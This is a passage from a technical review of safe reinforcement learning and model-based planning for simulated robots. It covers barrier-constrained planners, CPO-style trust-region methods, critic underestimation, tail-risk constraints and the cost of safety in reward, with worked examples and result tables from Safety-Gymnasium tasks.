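The convergence theory requires smooth networks whose derivatives do not change too quickly. Younger uses the MaxMin activation, which sorts each pair of numbers. It has a kink where the two are equal, so he replaces $|t|$ in its formula with $\sqrt{t^2+\delta^2}$, where $\delta=0.05$. He also rescales the weight matrix of layer $i$ after each training update so that the layer stretches distances by at most a factor $c_i$.

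For a network with $n$ layers, he proves that a step $\Delta$ produces a linearisation error of at most $\tfrac\beta2\|\Delta\|^2$, where

$$\beta\le\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}c_i\Big)\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\prod_{j\le i}c_j.$$

The proof changes the derivative of one activation layer at a time and adds up the effects. For three layers with a combined stretch factor $c$ of 1.5, $\beta$ is at most 104, so a step of length 0.01 has an error of at most about 0.005. For a step of length 0.1, the bound is 0.52. The stretch factor alone gives a tighter bound of 0.3 at that length, because the network's output and its linear approximation can each change by at most 0.15. The formula helps only for steps shorter than about 0.06. Its bound is a worst case, which the network approaches only where the paired inputs to its activations are nearly equal.

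Errors can also grow along the plan. If each predicted step can multiply an error by up to 1.5, ten steps can multiply it by up to about 58 and thirty steps by up to about 190,000.

In practice, bounding the layers seemed to help. With $c=1.5$, SCP+MPPI reached its cap of 40 iterations on 2–29% of steps in the easier task and 13–22% in the harder one, depending on the buffer. With unbounded networks, the ranges were 33–44% and 19–35%. Younger trained only one model for each task and bound, so some of the difference may come from chance variation between runs.

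### Results on PointGoal1 and PointGoal2

The tests used two navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In PointGoal1, a robot with two controls drives to a series of goals among 8 hazards. PointGoal2 has 10 hazards and 10 vases, and touching a vase also counts as a violation. The training data held 2,022 logged trajectories for PointGoal1 and 3,442 for PointGoal2, and Younger cut them off at the first violation.

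He gave MPPI and CEM about as much planning time as SCP+MPPI, enough for 65,536 sequences per round at $N=10$. In the main comparison, with $c=1.5$ and buffers from 0.1 to 0.5 m, 21% of SCP+MPPI's episodes ended in a violation, compared with 25% each for MPPI and CEM and 58% for SCP without a sampled start. The table gives SCP+MPPI's result minus the other planner's, with 95% intervals.

| Other planner | World models | Violation rate, percentage points | Return |
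|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | Two with $c=1.5$ | −3.8 (−9.0 to +1.5) | +0.07 (−0.13 to +0.25) |
| CEM | Two with $c=1.5$ | −3.3 (−8.4 to +1.7) | +0.18 (+0.06 to +0.31) |
| SCP without a sampled start | Two with $c=1.5$ | −36.7 (−43.8 to −28.8) | +0.17 (−0.05 to +0.40) |
| MPPI | All six | −0.1 (−2.8 to +2.5) | +0.06 (−0.09 to +0.20) |
| CEM | All six | +0.7 (−2.2 to +3.5) | +0.09 (−0.05 to +0.23) |

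SCP without the sampled start was the least safe planner on every model, so the sampled start clearly matters. There is no good evidence that SCP+MPPI is safer than sampling. Its four-point advantage could be due to chance, and it disappears when the comparison includes all six models with a ten-step horizon. The intervals for violations may also be too narrow, because they treat episodes as independent even though the same 30 layouts recur at every buffer size.

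Buffer size had a larger effect than the choice between SCP+MPPI and a sampler. On PointGoal1, raising the buffer from 0 to 0.5 m cut SCP+MPPI's violation rate from 57% to 7%, while the return peaked at 1.9 at 0.1 m and fell to 0.6 at 0.5 m. On PointGoal2, the violation rate fell from 37% to 13% at 0.1 and 0.2 m, but rose to 43% at 0.5 m, where the average return was negative. The samplers' results changed with buffer size in the same way.

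SCP+MPPI's advantage in return appears at longer horizons. These results come from PointGoal1 with a buffer of 0.2 m and 30 episodes per planner.

| Horizon | Return minus MPPI's | Return minus CEM's | SCP+MPPI's planning time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.10 (−0.61 to +0.33) | +0.21 (−0.17 to +0.57) | 0.4–0.7 s |
| 20 | +0.65 (+0.02 to +1.29) | +0.93 (+0.15 to +1.71) | 2.2 s |
| 30 | +1.13 (+0.40 to +1.90) | +0.98 (+0.07 to +1.91) | 3.6 s |

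Matching the planning time understated how well the samplers could do at $N=20$. CEM earned 2.58 with 512 sequences per round, but about 1.41 with 95,040. SCP+MPPI earned 2.34, so CEM with 512 sequences did at least as well in far less time. At $N=30$, SCP+MPPI earned 2.26, more than either sampler did with fewer sequences, although only the difference from CEM, which earned 1.22, was statistically clear. Each horizon also had its own world model, which might account for some of the change between horizons. At 3.6 seconds per step, planning an episode of 1,000 steps takes an hour.

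### What a certificate covers

Younger calls a plan certified if SCP has converged and the plan meets the barrier condition at every step to within $10^{-4}$. Such a plan is approximately a KKT point of the planning problem in the model. With $c=1.5$ and a horizon of ten, SCP+MPPI produced certified plans on 97% of steps on PointGoal1 without a buffer and 58% with a buffer of 0.5 m. On PointGoal2 it did so on 81% of steps without the buffer and 61% with it. SCP converged on only 53% of steps at a horizon of 20 and 32% at a horizon of 30.

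The certificate does not cover errors in the model. If the barrier network overestimates the distance to a hazard by 0.3 m and the buffer is 0.2 m, a certified plan can lead into the hazard. The network's output also may not be a valid control barrier function. Ames and colleagues require a suitable action to exist at every state, and a network trained to predict distance may not meet this requirement for a robot with momentum.

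The learned barrier still predicted violations well. With buffers of at least 0.1 m, about one in 2,000 steps where the plan satisfied the barrier condition was followed by a violation within $N$ steps, compared with one in 30 where the plan did not. SCP+MPPI had 12 violations without a warning from the barrier in 720 episodes, and the two samplers with matched planning time had 7 and 13. A sampler can run the same check on its own plan, so this benefit comes from the barrier network, not SCP.

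SCP can help with safety monitoring because, if it converges with barrier slack still in use and the penalty weights are large enough, no feasible plan lies close to the current one. SCP converged with slack in use on 1% of PointGoal1 steps without a buffer and 12% with a 0.5 m buffer. On PointGoal2, adding the buffer raised the share from 0% to 26%. When a sampler finds no safe sequence, by contrast, it is unclear whether none exists or the sampler drew too few. But SCP only rules out feasible plans near the current one, so a safe route may still exist on the other side of an obstacle.

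Younger's planner carries out the plan despite the signal, and he suggests a fallback controller as future work. The sampling planner in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) switches to a recovery mode when it finds no sequence that meets its barrier constraint, but that mode plans without the constraint.

### Gaps between time steps and errors in the model

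A plan can satisfy its constraints at every time step and still hit something between steps. Shi (2026), in *Dynamics-Aware Adaptive Corridors with Feasibility-Perturbed Trust-Region SQP for Certified Nonholonomic Motion Planning*, found this in 76 of 820 parking problems when an existing planner checked for collisions only at the sampled times. Shi's method keeps all four corners of the car inside a convex corridor during each interval, and shrinks the corridor to allow for their curved paths. It also corrects every optimiser step so that the trajectory obeys the dynamics and avoids obstacles even before the optimiser has converged. It solved 818 of the problems, and all 7,103 intermediate trajectories that Shi checked in the optimisation phase were usable. By contrast, when Younger's planner stops at its iteration cap, its plan may still violate the barrier. Shi's method needs a known vehicle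 model and known obstacles, and its guarantees apply only to the model.

Robust planning handles model error by requiring a plan to be safe under every model that fits the data. In *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC*, Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues (2024) learn the dynamics with a Gaussian process, which gives an uncertainty range around each prediction. Their controller samples several dynamics models from the Gaussian process and optimises the actions by sequential quadratic programming (SQP). *OpenSCvx* (2026) describes SQP with a convex quadratic model as a special case of sequential convex programming. The high-probability safety guarantee applies to the robust formulation, which covers the whole range of models, and a finite set of samples can only approximate that range.

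*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to a robot that learns while it operates, without resets. Every plan must satisfy the constraints under all plausible models and end in a known safe set, so the robot can always return to safety. Under at least one of those models, the plan must also reach a state where the robot expects to learn something. If the robot reaches that state, it collects the data, and if it ends up elsewhere, the discrepancy reveals an error in the model.

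The method provably keeps the robot safe throughout with high probability and comes close to the best safe performance in finite time. A sampling-based version has been tested on car racing and drone flight. The proof requires bounded noise, a safe set to start from, and a known upper bound on the complexity of the true dynamics. If the designer sets that bound too low, the true dynamics may lie outside the range of models that the plan covers.

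## Why a step that passes the approximate constraint can still be unsafe

Younger's planner can certify a plan in its learned model and still drive the robot into a hazard. CPO has a similar weakness. Its line search accepts a new policy $\pi'$ if the estimated surrogate cost $\hat L^C(\pi')$ is within the limit, but the true cost differs from that estimate by

$$J_C(\pi')-\hat L^C(\pi')=\big[J_C(\pi')-L^C(\pi')\big]+\big[L^C(\pi')-\hat L^C(\pi')\big].$$

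The first bracket is the surrogate's error, which would remain even with unlimited data. The second is the error from using only a few episodes and an imperfect cost critic, the network that predicts future cost. Even if both were zero, the constraint might limit the wrong quantity. For example, it might discount late hazards in a task that counts every hazard step equally, or limit average cost when a single bad episode can wreck the robot.

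CPO's worst-case bound covers only the first bracket. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, which extends CPO to constrain the probability of a costly episode rather than the average cost, acknowledges that its bounds and CPO's both omit the error in estimating advantages and costs from sampled episodes.

### Curvature inside the trust region

If a step has length $\|x\|$ and the true cost's curvature along it never exceeds $\kappa$, the linearised cost is wrong by at most $\tfrac12\kappa\|x\|^2$, as Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*. In the two-junction example, the error is the square of the change in probability. Halving a step quarters this error but only halves the predicted gain in return.

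Curvature matters most when the policy is at the cost limit, because CPO then moves parallel to the linearised limit. The predicted change in cost is zero, so any actual change comes from curvature. If the cost curves upwards in that direction, every such step ends above the limit. The line search catches only the part of this error that comes from linearising the surrogate.

Dai and colleagues respond by adapting the size of the trust region. Their algorithm, constrained gradient-based policy optimization (CGPO), solves CPO's subproblem with ordinary distance between parameters, then compares its predictions with what the new policy does. One ratio compares the actual and predicted changes in return, as in SCP. The other divides the distance from the limit by the prediction error:

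$$\zeta=\frac{|d-J_C(\pi_{k+1})|}{|J_C(\pi_{k+1})-\hat J_C(\pi_{k+1})|}.$$

The region shrinks if either ratio is below a lower threshold and grows if both reach an upper one. With a limit of 25, a predicted cost of 15 and an actual cost of 24, $\zeta$ is 0.11 and the region will usually shrink. But if CGPO predicts a cost of exactly 25 and the actual cost is 35, both distances are 10 and $\zeta$ is 1, which is above any threshold the paper allows. As printed, the rule can therefore enlarge the region straight after a violation. Dropping the absolute value in the numerator would fix this. In the paper's experiments, the adaptive region still gave higher returns and adhered more closely to the limit than a fixed one.

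### Noise from a small batch

Suppose a policy's true cost is exactly 25, the limit, and the average over 20 episodes has a standard error of 6.7, as in the earlier example. If the averages are roughly normal, the policy appears feasible in half of all batches. Collecting 80 episodes halves the standard error but leaves this proportion unchanged. More data does help detect policies that are clearly over the limit. A policy with a true cost of 30 appears feasible in 23% of 20-episode batches, but in only 7% of 80-episode batches.

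Rare, large costs make the measured cost even less reliable. The earlier robot's average cost of 25 comes entirely from one disastrous episode in 40. In 60% of 20-episode batches, no such episode occurs and the measured cost is zero. In the other 40%, the measured cost is at least 50, twice the limit.

Noise in the cost gradient sends the step in the wrong direction. In the two-parameter example from CPO, the true gradients are $g=(1,1)$ and $b=(1,0)$, and the trust-region radius is 0.2. Suppose the policy is at the cost limit and the estimated cost gradient is $(1,-0.2)$. CPO then takes the step $(0.039,0.196)$, which leaves the estimated cost unchanged but raises the true linearised cost by 0.039. If the estimate is $(1,0.2)$ instead, the true linearised cost falls by the same amount.

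Some remedies add their own noise. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that cost gradients can be noisy when costs are sparse or change abruptly, which makes CSPO's scaling less effective. Because CSPO divides by the squared length of the gradient, an estimate half as long as the true gradient doubles the correction.

### Critics that underestimate cost

The cost advantages in the surrogate depend on the critic. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that critics tend to underestimate cost, which makes dangerous actions look acceptable.

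Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's error for each is independently +2 or −2 with equal probability. The lower estimate is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the fourth, so it averages 9. An algorithm that learns from the lowest estimate therefore underestimates the cost, even though the errors average zero. Q-learning takes this minimum explicitly when it minimises cost. Policy-gradient methods can have the same problem indirectly, because moving towards actions with a low estimated cost favours those whose cost the critic underestimates.

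To measure the bias, Gao and colleagues ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. The estimates were consistently too low for both CPO and PID Lagrangian. This is good evidence for the bias, but not for its cause. CPO's critic estimates the current policy's cost without taking a minimum over actions, and a critic that lagged behind an increasingly dangerous policy would also underestimate the cost.

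Their method, memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation (MICE), stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited and adds an extra cost to similar states. It compresses each state, finds the ten nearest stored states, and computes

$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{l_i^2+\xi}},\qquad\xi=0.001,$$

where $l_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th of them. An identical state contributes 1 to the sum, while one at a distance of 0.1 contributes only 0.09. After normalising this intrinsic cost, MICE trains the critic on the real cost plus $\beta c^I$. The factor $\beta$ rises if the critic's estimate is below the observed cost and falls if it is above.

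MICE requires the real and intrinsic costs together to stay within the limit $d$. If the intrinsic costs add up to $I$, the real cost must stay within $d-I$. The safety margin $I$ depends on how often the policy comes near known hazards. This margin lowers CPO's worst-case bound by the same amount, which is little help at ordinary settings.

If the critic underestimated cost by the same amount in every state, CPO's choice between actions would not change, because the constant cancels in the comparison. Extra cost is most useful in the states where the critic underestimates cost. In an ablation that supports this, Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant. The return fell, and a constant of 5 led to more frequent violations than a constant of 3.

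In tests on four navigation and four locomotion tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and six random seeds, MICE violated the limit much less than PID Lagrangian and CUP, with similar or better returns. On the locomotion tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Its critic's error was also close to zero.

MICE can store a hazard only after entering it, and the experiments assume that the environment reports costs without noise. The correction also fades over time because the formula, as printed, multiplies $\beta$ by $\gamma^n$ at the $n$-th critic update. With $\gamma=0.99$, this factor falls below 0.01 after about 460 updates. This decay allows the critic to converge to the true cost, but it would also weaken the response to any later underestimation.

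### A discounted surrogate for an undiscounted limit

Safety benchmarks usually limit the undiscounted sum of costs over a finite episode, while CPO's surrogate estimates a discounted sum over an infinite horizon. A step can lower one of these sums while raising the other.

Suppose a new route saves the robot 5 hazard steps at the start of the episode but adds 10 hazard steps starting at step 300. The true cost rises by 5. With $\gamma=0.99$, the 10 late steps add only 0.5 to the discounted cost, so it falls by 4.4. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 gives a predicted rise of 2.4, which at least has the right sign, but it also makes the horizon factor in CPO's worst-case bound 100 times larger.

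Dai and colleagues measured this kind of error in simple environments. They divided the error in the predicted change in cost by the actual change. The conventional estimate had relative errors above 1, so it was less accurate than predicting no change at all, which would give an error of exactly 1.

CGPO avoids the mismatch by differentiating the undiscounted cost along the simulated episode. This requires a differentiable simulator, in which the next state is a known smooth function of the current state and action. To keep the gradients stable, CGPO splits each episode into short windows and uses a critic to estimate the cost after each window. The critic takes the time step as an input because less cost remains from the same state near the end of an episode.

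The comparison used four simulated control tasks with five random seeds. The table shows the percentage of updates near the limit that violated it. CPO has no entry for the half-cheetah because it did not find the best feasible policy there.

| Task | CPO | CUP | CGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 6.0 | 19.2 | 4.0 |
| Reacher | 30.7 | 56.1 | 14.3 |
| Half-cheetah | – | 57.4 | 7.3 |
| Ant | 24.6 | 29.8 | 6.4 |

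CGPO also uses exact derivatives from the simulator, which are less noisy than gradients estimated from sampled actions. These derivatives alone do not explain its results, since two Lagrangian methods with simulator derivatives violated the limit in 24–68% of such updates. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the discount.

CGPO's estimates were less accurate for the half-cheetah, whose dynamics are less smooth. For two tasks without a differentiable simulator, the researchers obtained gradients from a learned world model, which worked but took more computation. CGPO's designers ran these tests themselves, and neither *Embedding Safety into RL* nor the ProSh paper discussed below includes CGPO in its comparisons.

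### Averages that allow rare bad episodes

Even a perfect estimate of average cost is the same for a robot that spends 25 steps in hazards every episode and one that spends 1,000 steps in hazards in one episode out of 40 and none in the rest. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) differs between them because it averages only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. With $\alpha=0.125$, CVaR is 25 for the first robot and 200 for the second.

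Kim and Oh (2022) built this measure into a trust-region method in *TRC*. They assume that the total cost is normally distributed, which gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=J_C(\pi)+k_\alpha\,\sigma(\pi),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total cost and $k_\alpha$ is 1.65 for $\alpha=0.125$. TRC trains an additional network to predict the squared total cost, from which it calculates the variance. It then replaces both terms with surrogates, linearises the result and solves CPO's subproblem. If the subproblem is infeasible, TRC takes a recovery step that lowers the estimated CVaR.

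The normal assumption can fail badly for rare events. For the robot with one bad episode in 40, it gives a CVaR of 282 at $\alpha=0.125$, which is a conservative overestimate. At $\alpha=0.01$ it gives 441, although the true value is 1,000. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* also finds that the normal tail underestimated the risk in its experiments.

Kim and Oh tested TRC on three simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The limit on CVaR was 0.025 per time step. The table shows average violations per step, with the CVaR in brackets.

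| Robot | CPO | TRC |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.020 (0.058) | 0.003 (0.017) |
| Car | 0.011 (0.041) | 0.002 (0.016) |
| Doggo | 0.021 (0.056) | 0.004 (0.019) |

CPO's averages are all below 0.025, but its bad episodes are well above that value. CPO was tested with three limits on its average cost, and the best result was reported for each task, so a stricter limit might have met the tail target with a lower score. The CVaR values in the table were also calculated with the normal formula, so these results do not test the assumption behind the method.

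Policies trained in simulation then controlled a real wheeled robot for ten episodes each. CPO's policy hit an obstacle in four episodes and TRC's in none. If the two policies were equally safe, all four collisions would come from the same policy about 9% of the time. TRC's zero collisions in ten episodes are also consistent with a true collision rate as high as 26%.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* uses an inequality that holds for any distribution with finite variance, so it does not need to assume that costs are normally distributed. To keep the probability of exceeding the limit at or below $\varepsilon$, it requires the average cost to be at least $\sigma\sqrt{1/\varepsilon-1}$ below the limit. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, $\sigma=4$ and a limit of 25, the average must be 7.6 or less, whereas 18.4 would be enough if the costs were normal.

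According to the paper, this estimate is more stable than counting violations or averaging the worst episodes, because a strict threshold leaves few episodes to count. At a violation rate of 1%, 82% of 20-episode batches contain no violation. But the estimate has this advantage only when smaller costs occur often enough to reveal the variance. If a batch contains no cost, the measured average and variance are both zero, and the policy passes this test too.

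State-wise methods limit the highest cost at any step of an episode. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) writes this maximum as the sum of the increases in the running maximum. If the costs in an episode are 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the running maximum rises by 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.3, which add up to the maximum, 0.5. The method can then apply trust-region surrogates to the expected sum. It uses a finite horizon without discounting, so it also avoids the mismatch that Dai and colleagues identified.

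If the cost is 1 in a hazard and 0 elsewhere, the expected maximum is the probability of entering a hazard at least once. The earlier robot averaged 0.5 hazard steps but entered a hazard in only 1% of episodes, so its expected maximum is 0.01. Among later variants, *Learn With Imagination* (2023) uses a surrogate upper bound to keep what it calls an "imaginary" cost non-positive at every step, and *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) is designed to satisfy state-wise constraints with high probability. These methods still have to predict the new policy's behaviour from the old policy's data.

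### How the errors make the cost oscillate

Suppose the cost limit is 25, the true cost is 24, and an unrestricted update would raise it by 4. About one in five batches of 20 episodes has an average cost of 18 or less. CPO then calculates a margin of at least 7 and takes the full TRPO step without using the cost gradient, which raises the true cost to 28. If the next batch's average is above the limit, CPO lowers the cost, and the reward gradient then pushes it up again.

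*Embedding Safety into RL* attributes CPO's oscillation to noisy cost advantages and to a constraint that affects the update only when the cost is near the limit. The same false margin does less harm in C-TRPO. With its usual settings, a measured margin of 7 lets the predicted cost rise by at most 0.37, so the true cost would reach only about 24.4 if the surrogate is accurate. P3O's hinge penalty has the same weakness as CPO's constraint, because it is zero until the predicted cost exceeds the limit.

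The paper also states that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction with infinitely many samples. This is too generous, since the surrogate's own error would remain.

### No guarantee for the individual update

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) object in *PROSH* that trust-region methods never formally guarantee a safe update, even late in training. CPO's bound limits the size of a violation but does not rule one out.

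An alternative, ProSh, gives the robot a budget for expected future cost. A critic estimates the lowest cost achievable after each action, and a shield adjusts the policy's action probabilities to keep the expected cost within the budget. For example, ignoring discounting, if the remaining budget is 10, the proposed actions require 16, and the safest action requires 4, the shield chooses the safest action half the time.

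ProSh guarantees that the expected discounted cost exceeds the initial budget by at most $2\Delta/(1-\gamma_c)$, where $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for cost. With $\gamma_c=0.99$, an error of 0.1 allows an excess of 20, while the limits in the experiments were 5 and 10. Nobody can measure the largest error during training, and it may occur in a state the robot has hardly visited. The guarantee also depends on the same kind of critic that Gao and colleagues found to be too optimistic. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues adjust the critic's training to reduce underestimation. They report only occasional small violations in six tasks, while the costs of CPO and FOCOPS kept fluctuating.

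Supporters of trust regions can reply that they can make violations small and infrequent, at a price in reward or training time. Suppose each update brings the measured cost exactly to a chosen target and the only error is sampling noise. With a limit of 25 and episode costs that have a standard deviation of 30, the results are:

| Target | Infeasible policies, 20 episodes | Average excess | Infeasible policies, 80 episodes | Average excess |
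|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 2.7 | 50% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 23% | 0.9 | 7% | 0.1 |
| 15 | 7% | 0.2 | 0.1% | Below 0.01 |

Policies that satisfy the constraint count as zero in the average excess. Over 1,000 updates with 20 episodes each, lowering the target from 25 to 20 would reduce cost regret from about 2,700 to 900.

A smaller trust region reduces the error from curvature, but not the error in the estimate of the current policy's cost. C-TRPO's barrier slows the approach to the limit, but it relies on the same estimate, and *Embedding Safety into RL* does not analyse how the method behaves with finitely many samples. A margin works well when errors are about as likely to be high as low, as in the table, but it offers little protection when a batch contains no sign of the danger. If the one disastrous episode in 40 is missing from a batch, the robot passes with a target of 15 just as it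 does with a target of 25.

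## What feasibility costs in reward

Lowering the target cost from 25 to 20 protects against noise, but the robot gives up whatever reward those five hazard steps would have earned. Every constrained method gives up some reward to satisfy its constraints. In a single update, the amount depends on how strongly the reward and cost gradients conflict and how much margin the policy has left. Over a whole run, it also depends on how often updates must repair a violation instead of increasing reward.

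### One update from the same policy

In the two-parameter example, the policy starts 0.05 below the cost limit. Both parameters raise the return, but only the first raises the cost. The table shows the step each update formula gives when the return and cost are linearised.

| Method | Step | Change in return | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | (0.141, 0.141) | +0.283 | −0.091 |
| CPO | (0.050, 0.194) | +0.244 | 0 |
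| PCPO | (0.050, 0.141) | +0.191 | 0 |
| C-TRPO, barrier $-\log u$, $\beta=1$ | (0.0005, 0.200) | +0.200 | 0.0495 |
| C-TRPO, barrier $u\log u$, $\beta=1$ | (0.009, 0.195) | +0.205 | 0.041 |
| SCA, $\tau=3.54$, no damping or averaging | (0.024, 0.083) | +0.106 | 0.026 |
| SB-TRPO, $\omega=0.75$ | (−0.150, 0.021) | −0.129 | 0.200 |

One step in a toy problem is not enough to rank these methods. CPO leads C-TRPO because it uses up the margin, which it can do only once. If the gradients stay the same, both methods gain about 0.2 in every later update, so after ten updates CPO has gained 2.04 and C-TRPO 2.00. PCPO keeps falling behind because its projection shortens every step that would otherwise break the limit. It gains only 0.141 in each later update and 1.46 over the ten.

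SCA's result depends on $\tau$. With $\tau=3.54$, the cost constraint shortens the step to 0.086. With $\tau=1.25$, the constrained step is 0.2 long and runs parallel to the limit, so it gains 0.200 and leaves the whole margin to the limit unused, almost exactly like C-TRPO. Damping reduces the gain, and with $\eta_k=0.1$ SCA would gain only a tenth of the amount in the table.

SB-TRPO looks worst because the example has a positive cost limit, which the method does not account for. It requires 75% of the largest possible cost reduction even though the policy is already feasible. Most of its reward loss comes from averaging the reward step and the cost step. Kanwar and colleagues derive an exact solution to the same subproblem, which here is $(-0.150,0.132)$. It achieves the same cost reduction and loses only 0.018 in reward.

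### The angle and the margin

The trust region is a sphere when $H$ measures distance, and this gives a simple formula for CPO's loss. Let $\psi$ be the angle between the reward and cost gradients, measured with the inverse Fisher matrix as before. Let

$$m=\frac{-c}{\sqrt{2\delta s}}$$

be the constraint margin divided by the largest change in linearised cost that the trust region allows. The cost constraint requires a full-length step to point at least $\arccos m$ away from the direction that raises cost fastest. If the TRPO step already does, CPO takes it. Otherwise CPO turns the step by the missing angle, and its gain is

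$$\cos(\arccos m-\psi)$$

times TRPO's. In the example, $m=0.25$ and $\psi=45°$, so CPO turns the step by 30.5° and keeps 86% of the gain. The table gives this percentage for other cases. A negative $m$ means that the policy is infeasible, and a negative percentage means that the return falls.

| Angle between gradients | $m=0.5$ | $m=0.25$ | $m=0$ | $m=-0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 50% | 25% | 0% | −50% |
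| 30° | 87% | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| 45° | 97% | 86% | 71% | 26% |
| 60° | 100% | 96% | 87% | 50% |
| 90° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |

When the projection is active, PCPO with $L=H$ keeps a fraction $\sin^2\psi+m\cos\psi$ of TRPO's reward gain. At the constraint limit, where $m=0$, this fraction is $\sin^2\psi$, compared with $\sin\psi$ for CPO. At $\psi=30°$, PCPO therefore keeps 25% of TRPO's gain and CPO keeps 50%.

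C-TRPO keeps

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{\chi}{1+\chi}\cos^2\psi},\qquad \chi=\beta\,\phi''(u_k)\,s.$$

Close to the limit, $\chi$ is large and this expression approaches $\sin\psi$, so C-TRPO gives up as much reward just before the limit as CPO does at the limit. C-TRPO also gives up reward well before the limit. At a margin of 0.30, CPO takes the full TRPO step and gains 0.283, while C-TRPO gains 0.208 with the logarithmic barrier and 0.222 with $u\log u$.

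Some of this loss is unavoidable. At a constrained optimum where the cost equals its limit, the reward gradient is the cost gradient times the Lagrange multiplier, so the two gradients align and $\psi=0$. As training converges to such an optimum, the available gain therefore shrinks to zero for every method. A small gain late in training may just mean that the policy has reached the best return the limit allows.

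The angles that Kanwar and colleagues measured in the car-circling task suggest that the conflict between reward and cost can be mild. SB-TRPO's updates there were well below 75° from the direction that lowers cost and 60° to 70° from the reward gradient. If the Fisher matrix were the identity, SB-TRPO's formula would produce the latter angles when the reward and cost gradients are about 91° to 99° apart. Even an infeasible policy could then lower its cost with little loss of reward, and the poor returns of CPO and C-TRPO on this task would come from recovery steps that ignore reward rather than from the conflict itself. However, when a network has thousands of parameters, independent noise also pushes two estimated gradients towards 90°, so the true gradients may conflict more than these angles suggest.

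### Starting above the limit

The methods differ more when the policy is infeasible. The table uses the same example but starts 0.10 over the limit.

| Method | Excess above which the step ignores reward | Change in return | Margin after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.20 | +0.073 | 0 |
| PCPO | None | +0.041 | 0 |
| C-TRPO | 0 | −0.200 | 0.100 |
| SCA, $\tau=3.54$, no damping or averaging | 0.071 | −0.141 | 0.041 |
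| SB-TRPO, $\omega=0.75$ | None | −0.129 | 0.050 |

A full recovery step changes the return by $-\cos\psi$ times TRPO's gain. The return falls most when the reward and cost gradients point the same way, and it does not change to first order when they are orthogonal. Even then, the policy misses the gain that a reward-seeking step would have brought.

SCA's minimal relaxation works much like a recovery step. When the surrogate constraint is infeasible, Yu and colleagues solve a problem that does not include the return. Without averaging, the surrogate constraint is infeasible when the excess is above $\|b\|^2/(4\tau)$, so with a larger $\tau$, SCA stops optimizing the return at a smaller excess. Damping limits the loss in return. With $\eta_k=0.1$, three updates reduce the excess from 0.10 to 0.058, where the subproblem is feasible again, and the return falls by only 0.042. The policy remains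 infeasible throughout, whereas C-TRPO restores feasibility in one update but reduces the return by 0.2.

After recovery, C-TRPO can lose more reward than CPO if it resumes near the cost limit with aligned gradients. At $\psi=0$ and a margin of 0.05, its logarithmic barrier allows 5% of TRPO's gain, compared with 25% for CPO. C-TRPO's step shrinks in proportion to the margin. Hysteresis gives it a larger margin but requires a longer recovery.

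### Safe policies that do nothing useful

With a limit of zero, recovery may never end, and the policy can settle into behaviour that is safe but useless. In Kanwar and colleagues' videos of the trained policies, the CPO and C-TRPO cars drove back and forth near the centre in the circling task. In a task with goals and hazards, they avoided the area that contained both. The simulated swimmers sometimes moved backwards or stayed in place.

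Primal-dual methods have a related problem when the cost limit is zero. Costs are never negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. If it grows too large, the policy stays too conservative for the rest of training.

The researchers also trained several baselines with a limit of 15 to see how much the limit mattered. The table gives the percentage of episodes without a violation and the "safe reward", which counts the return of any episode with a violation as zero. Both are averages over five seeds.

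| Task and method | Limit 0 | Limit 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Car Circle, CPO | 0.96 (99%) | 8.3 (54%) |
| Car Circle, C-TRPO | 0.54 (97%) | 11 (69%) |
| Point Push, CPO | −1.2 (77%) | 0.24 (61%) |
| Point Push, C-TRPO | −1.4 (83%) | 0.48 (58%) |
| Point Goal, CPO | −1.3 (86%) | 0.29 (69%) |
| Point Goal, C-TRPO | −2.2 (88%) | 1.2 (66%) |

In Kanwar and colleagues' results, the looser limit raised safe reward on Car Circle roughly ninefold for CPO and twentyfold for C-TRPO, even though many more episodes counted as zero. This contradicts their conclusion that on easier tasks, including Car Circle, the looser limit made the baselines less safe without improving rewards much. A zero limit therefore causes much of the useless behaviour, at least in methods with a separate recovery phase. In the swimming task, fewer than 1% of CPO and C-TRPO episodes were free of violations under the looser limit,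 so their safe reward was close to zero however much reward the swimmers collected.

The researchers estimate that learning requires an average cost of about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks and 10 on Point Push, but well below 1 on the circling and speed-limit tasks. If so, a limit loose enough to allow learning on one task can block it on another. These figures also vary with the algorithm and the network, so a designer cannot look them up.

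SB-TRPO accounts for reward in its update but still loses some return over time as it reduces cost. In a hopping task with a speed limit, its return rose quickly, then slowly declined while its cost improved. This is consistent with its update rule, which requires the same fraction of the best possible cost reduction however small the remaining cost is.

### Settings that trade reward for safety

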